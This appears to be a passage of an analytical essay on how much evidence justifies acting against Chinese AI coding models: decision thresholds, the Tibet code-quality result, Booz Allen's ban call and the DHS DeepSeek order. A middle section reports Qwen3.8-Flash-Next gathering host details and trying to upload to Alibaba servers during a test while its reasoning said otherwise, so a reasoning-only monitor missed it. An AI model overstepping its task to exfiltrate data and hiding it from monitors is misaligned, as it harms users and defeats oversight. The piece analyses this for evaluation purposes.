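If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the finding is real. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 80%, the figure Kline and Walters used for investigating employers. They call their version of the rule an economic standard of reasonable doubt. They also considered a regulator who distrusts the estimated distribution of discrimination and guards against the worst case that fits the data. That regulator's threshold was only slightly higher, at 83%.

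P should be the probability that the effect is large enough to matter, meaning that it exceeds the limit the tester chose in advance, and C_miss should be the harm done by an effect of that size. The hiring researchers could reasonably ask whether a firm's racial gap was exactly zero, because US law prohibits any discrimination by race. For code, almost any phrase changes the rate of vulnerable programs a little, so the probability of some effect is close to 100% and doesn't help the tester decide what to do.

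The table applies the rule to four possible responses. The costs are invented, and each row assumes the decision-maker has already taken the steps above it.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act if P exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on new tasks | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Warn users | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Restrict in sensitive systems | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Ban everywhere | 9 : 1 | 90% |

Retesting one wording takes a few hundred to a few thousand answers, so a false alarm wastes little. A mistaken warning hurts the developer and makes people less likely to heed the next one. Restricting a model in power stations or government networks forces some teams to switch, but an extra flaw does the most damage there. A general ban needs strong evidence, partly because the restriction has already prevented most of the harm. The ban would make code safer in less sensitive uses, but everyone would lose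 a cheap model.

On the rough figures above, the probability that the Tibet result is a real effect is 4% if such effects are rare and 32% if one wording in ten has one. A probability of 4% is enough to justify a retest, and 32% is enough to justify a warning as well, but neither is high enough to justify a restriction.

Suppose the retest has 80% power. If it finds a significant difference in the same direction, the 4% rises to 58% and the 32% to 94%, high enough to justify a restriction in either case. If it finds no significant difference, the figures fall to about 1% and 9%, and even the warning is no longer justified.

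### Why a reversible step needs less evidence

When more evidence is coming, the choice is usually between acting now and acting later. Suppose switching to another model costs a company $10,000 a month. If the suspected effect is real, staying with the current model costs $20,000 a month more than switching. A retest will show in a month whether the effect is real.

The company could suspend the model until then. This costs $10,000 if the alarm is false and saves $20,000 if it is real, so suspension makes sense when P is above 33%. It could instead sign a non-cancellable two-year contract with another supplier. A false alarm then costs $240,000, but signing now instead of next month still saves only $20,000 if the effect is real. The threshold for signing today is 240/260, or 92%.

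The same reasoning favours conditions that expire. If an agency restricts a model for six months and states what test result would end the restriction, a mistaken decision does less harm, and the developer has a reason to supply the missing data.

### What supports a claim about cause or intent

The rule should use the probability of the claim that justifies the action. That probability falls as the claim extends from a real difference to its cause and then to intent. Suppose a difference is 90% likely to be real, a real difference is 70% likely to be caused by identity, and a difference caused by identity is 10% likely to be deliberate. The probability of sabotage is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 6%.

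| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The answers differ | A corrected result on fresh answers and new tasks, scored by a blinded judge |
| Identity causes the difference | A larger effect than placebo and mirror prompts produce, on a fixed host |
| Someone planted it | Training data, internal messages, training code or testimony from the developer |

Collecting more answers can't settle whether a flaw was planted if an accidental flaw would make the model produce the same answers at the same rates. Each answer is then equally likely under both explanations, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. Bad behavior that appears only after an exact, meaningless string of characters would be hard to explain as an accident, but an accident could plausibly produce the loose political association that CrowdStrike suspects.

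Kline and colleagues note that in employment cases, US courts can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment, and that a large statistical disparity is sometimes enough to establish an initial case. They think it is unclear whether an experiment like theirs would be enough by itself to win a lawsuit. Inferring a motive is more reasonable for an employer than for a model's developer, because people at the employer set the hiring practices and usually choose whom to call, while the developer may never have seen the model's behaviour.

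If a model's weights are open, a tester can record its internal activity while it reads "Tibet", suppress the part that distinguishes that prompt from a mirror prompt, and check whether the code improves. An improvement would be good evidence about the cause. If the developer also published an earlier version of the model, the tester can run the same grid on both to see whether the difference appeared during later training. The gap between American and Chinese contractors disappeared in the altered version of Qwen3-Coder, which suggests that such a difference can be removed. These tests can't establish what the people who trained the model intended.

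A model's written reasoning can also be evidence, for instance if the model writes that it will do a worse job because of who the customer is. But the reasoning doesn't always match what the model does, as a recent case involving another Qwen model shows.

### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to Beijing during a security test. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model gathered details about its host computer and then tried to upload to Alibaba's cloud storage. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. The model had indicated in its written reasoning that it would not do this, so a monitor that read only the reasoning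 would have missed the attempt.

To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. The Indian Express reports that some of the web addresses the model filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour and didn't measure how often it happens unprompted. They are right about the follow-up experiment, because a model that has to complete a command with an address will supply one, and it has probably seen many Alibaba addresses in training.

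Cohere says the original attempt happened without any such help, and it reports a rate of fewer than one attempt per 100,000 actions in its tests. It calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts. That projection is uncertain if the rate comes from very few events. For example, if the tests produced one attempt in 100,000 independent actions, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to about 560 attempts a week. The rate in ordinary use could also be higher or lower than in Cohere's tests.

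Comparing Qwen with other models would also help. If American models occasionally try to upload files to Amazon's or Google's servers, the Qwen result is a general problem with coding agents and not a sign of Chinese espionage. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and outside researchers suggested that if Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

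Cohere later published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that one initial sceptic who reviewed them found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious addresses but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate and, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can. The release of the records is especially useful because Cohere sells its own models to governments and could gain business from distrust of Chinese ones.

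A company running the model can act before resolving any of this. Blocking an agent's connections to unknown servers takes little effort, is easy to reverse and is sensible for any model, so even a small probability of a real leak justifies it. Accusing Alibaba of espionage would require far more evidence than Cohere has.

### Booz Allen's call for a ban

Booz Allen went much further, basing its call for a ban in government and critical infrastructure on one experiment. It writes that all four Chinese models it tested "failed to demonstrate trustworthy behaviors and should be banned". One of them, Kimi K2.5, produced code that got no worse for the US government user, and the firm says it performed best overall. The case against Kimi must therefore rest on its refusals of politically sensitive tasks or on its origin.

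The firm also argues that delay is expensive. It compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the United States is still removing at a cost of billions of dollars, and expects that removing AI-written code later would be far harder. This raises C_miss and so lowers the probability needed to act. The argument is fair, but it mainly supports limits on new uses in sensitive systems, which would stop the removal cost from growing while someone repeats the test with the missing controls.

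Two of its other arguments don't depend on the experiment. One is that an American ban would be symmetrical because China already keeps American models out. The other is that existing supply-chain law justifies a restriction by country of origin. Its milder advice to private companies is to keep untrusted foreign models out of sensitive coding work unless the models have been independently tested and are under contract controls and continuous monitoring.

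### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

The US government has since used supply-chain law against one Chinese developer. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an order on 24 July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built using DeepSeek, and may not buy new ones.

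The published reasons for the order mostly concern data. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS cited the company's servers in China, the Chinese government's legal access to private companies' infrastructure, and the personal information users give when opening an account. DHS also warned that prompts from officials could reach China and yield intelligence about Americans or government programmes. The published accounts mention no finding that DeepSeek writes worse code for particular users.

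*US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, in The Straits Times, quotes DHS as warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". As an example, the order cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason not to install the app, but they are hardly evidence about the weights. MeriTalk reports that DHS also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful content. That concern is closer to what differential tests measure, but it applies to every language model to some degree. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, in CyberScoop, notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

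The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that neither order gives detailed reasons.

### Excluding a supplier without behavioural proof

The case for such orders is that a government can decline to buy a product without proving that the supplier did anything wrong, just as a bank can reject a vendor because it dislikes where the vendor stores data. DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government restrict technology on supply-chain security grounds. If a comparable product is available at a similar price, a mistaken exclusion does the buyer little harm, so the rule gives a low threshold for excluding a product.

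Buyers also have a good practical reason to act before harm is proven. Testing a grid of prompts can't rule out a trigger that no tester thought to try, so a buyer who waits for proof may never get it. For a defence network, the possibility that a foreign government could pressure the developer may be enough reason to act.

The argument is weaker for an open-weight model that an agency runs on its own servers. DeepSeek's data collection and servers in China are then mostly irrelevant, unless the model can make network connections, as Qwen tried to do. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions cover models running on government computers. The DHS order seems to cover some of these cases, because it includes third-party products developed using DeepSeek.

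A ban also burdens people other than the buyer. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that affected contractors must make reasonable inquiries about whether they or their subcontractors supplied products containing DeepSeek or used it in their work, and report any they find within three business days. China's foreign ministry, quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, objected to what it called the "over-generalization of national security". Agencies can request exceptions, but CyberScoop reports that they need a "compelling justification", such as being unable to carry out a critical task.

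A government can reasonably exclude a supplier because of where it is based or how it handles data, provided it gives that as the reason. If the government also cites a coding test, that test has to meet the same standard as any other, and a failed replication would count against that part of the case. A ban based on jurisdiction may reduce the risk of foreign access, but agencies that switch to an American model still have to check that the code it writes is secure.
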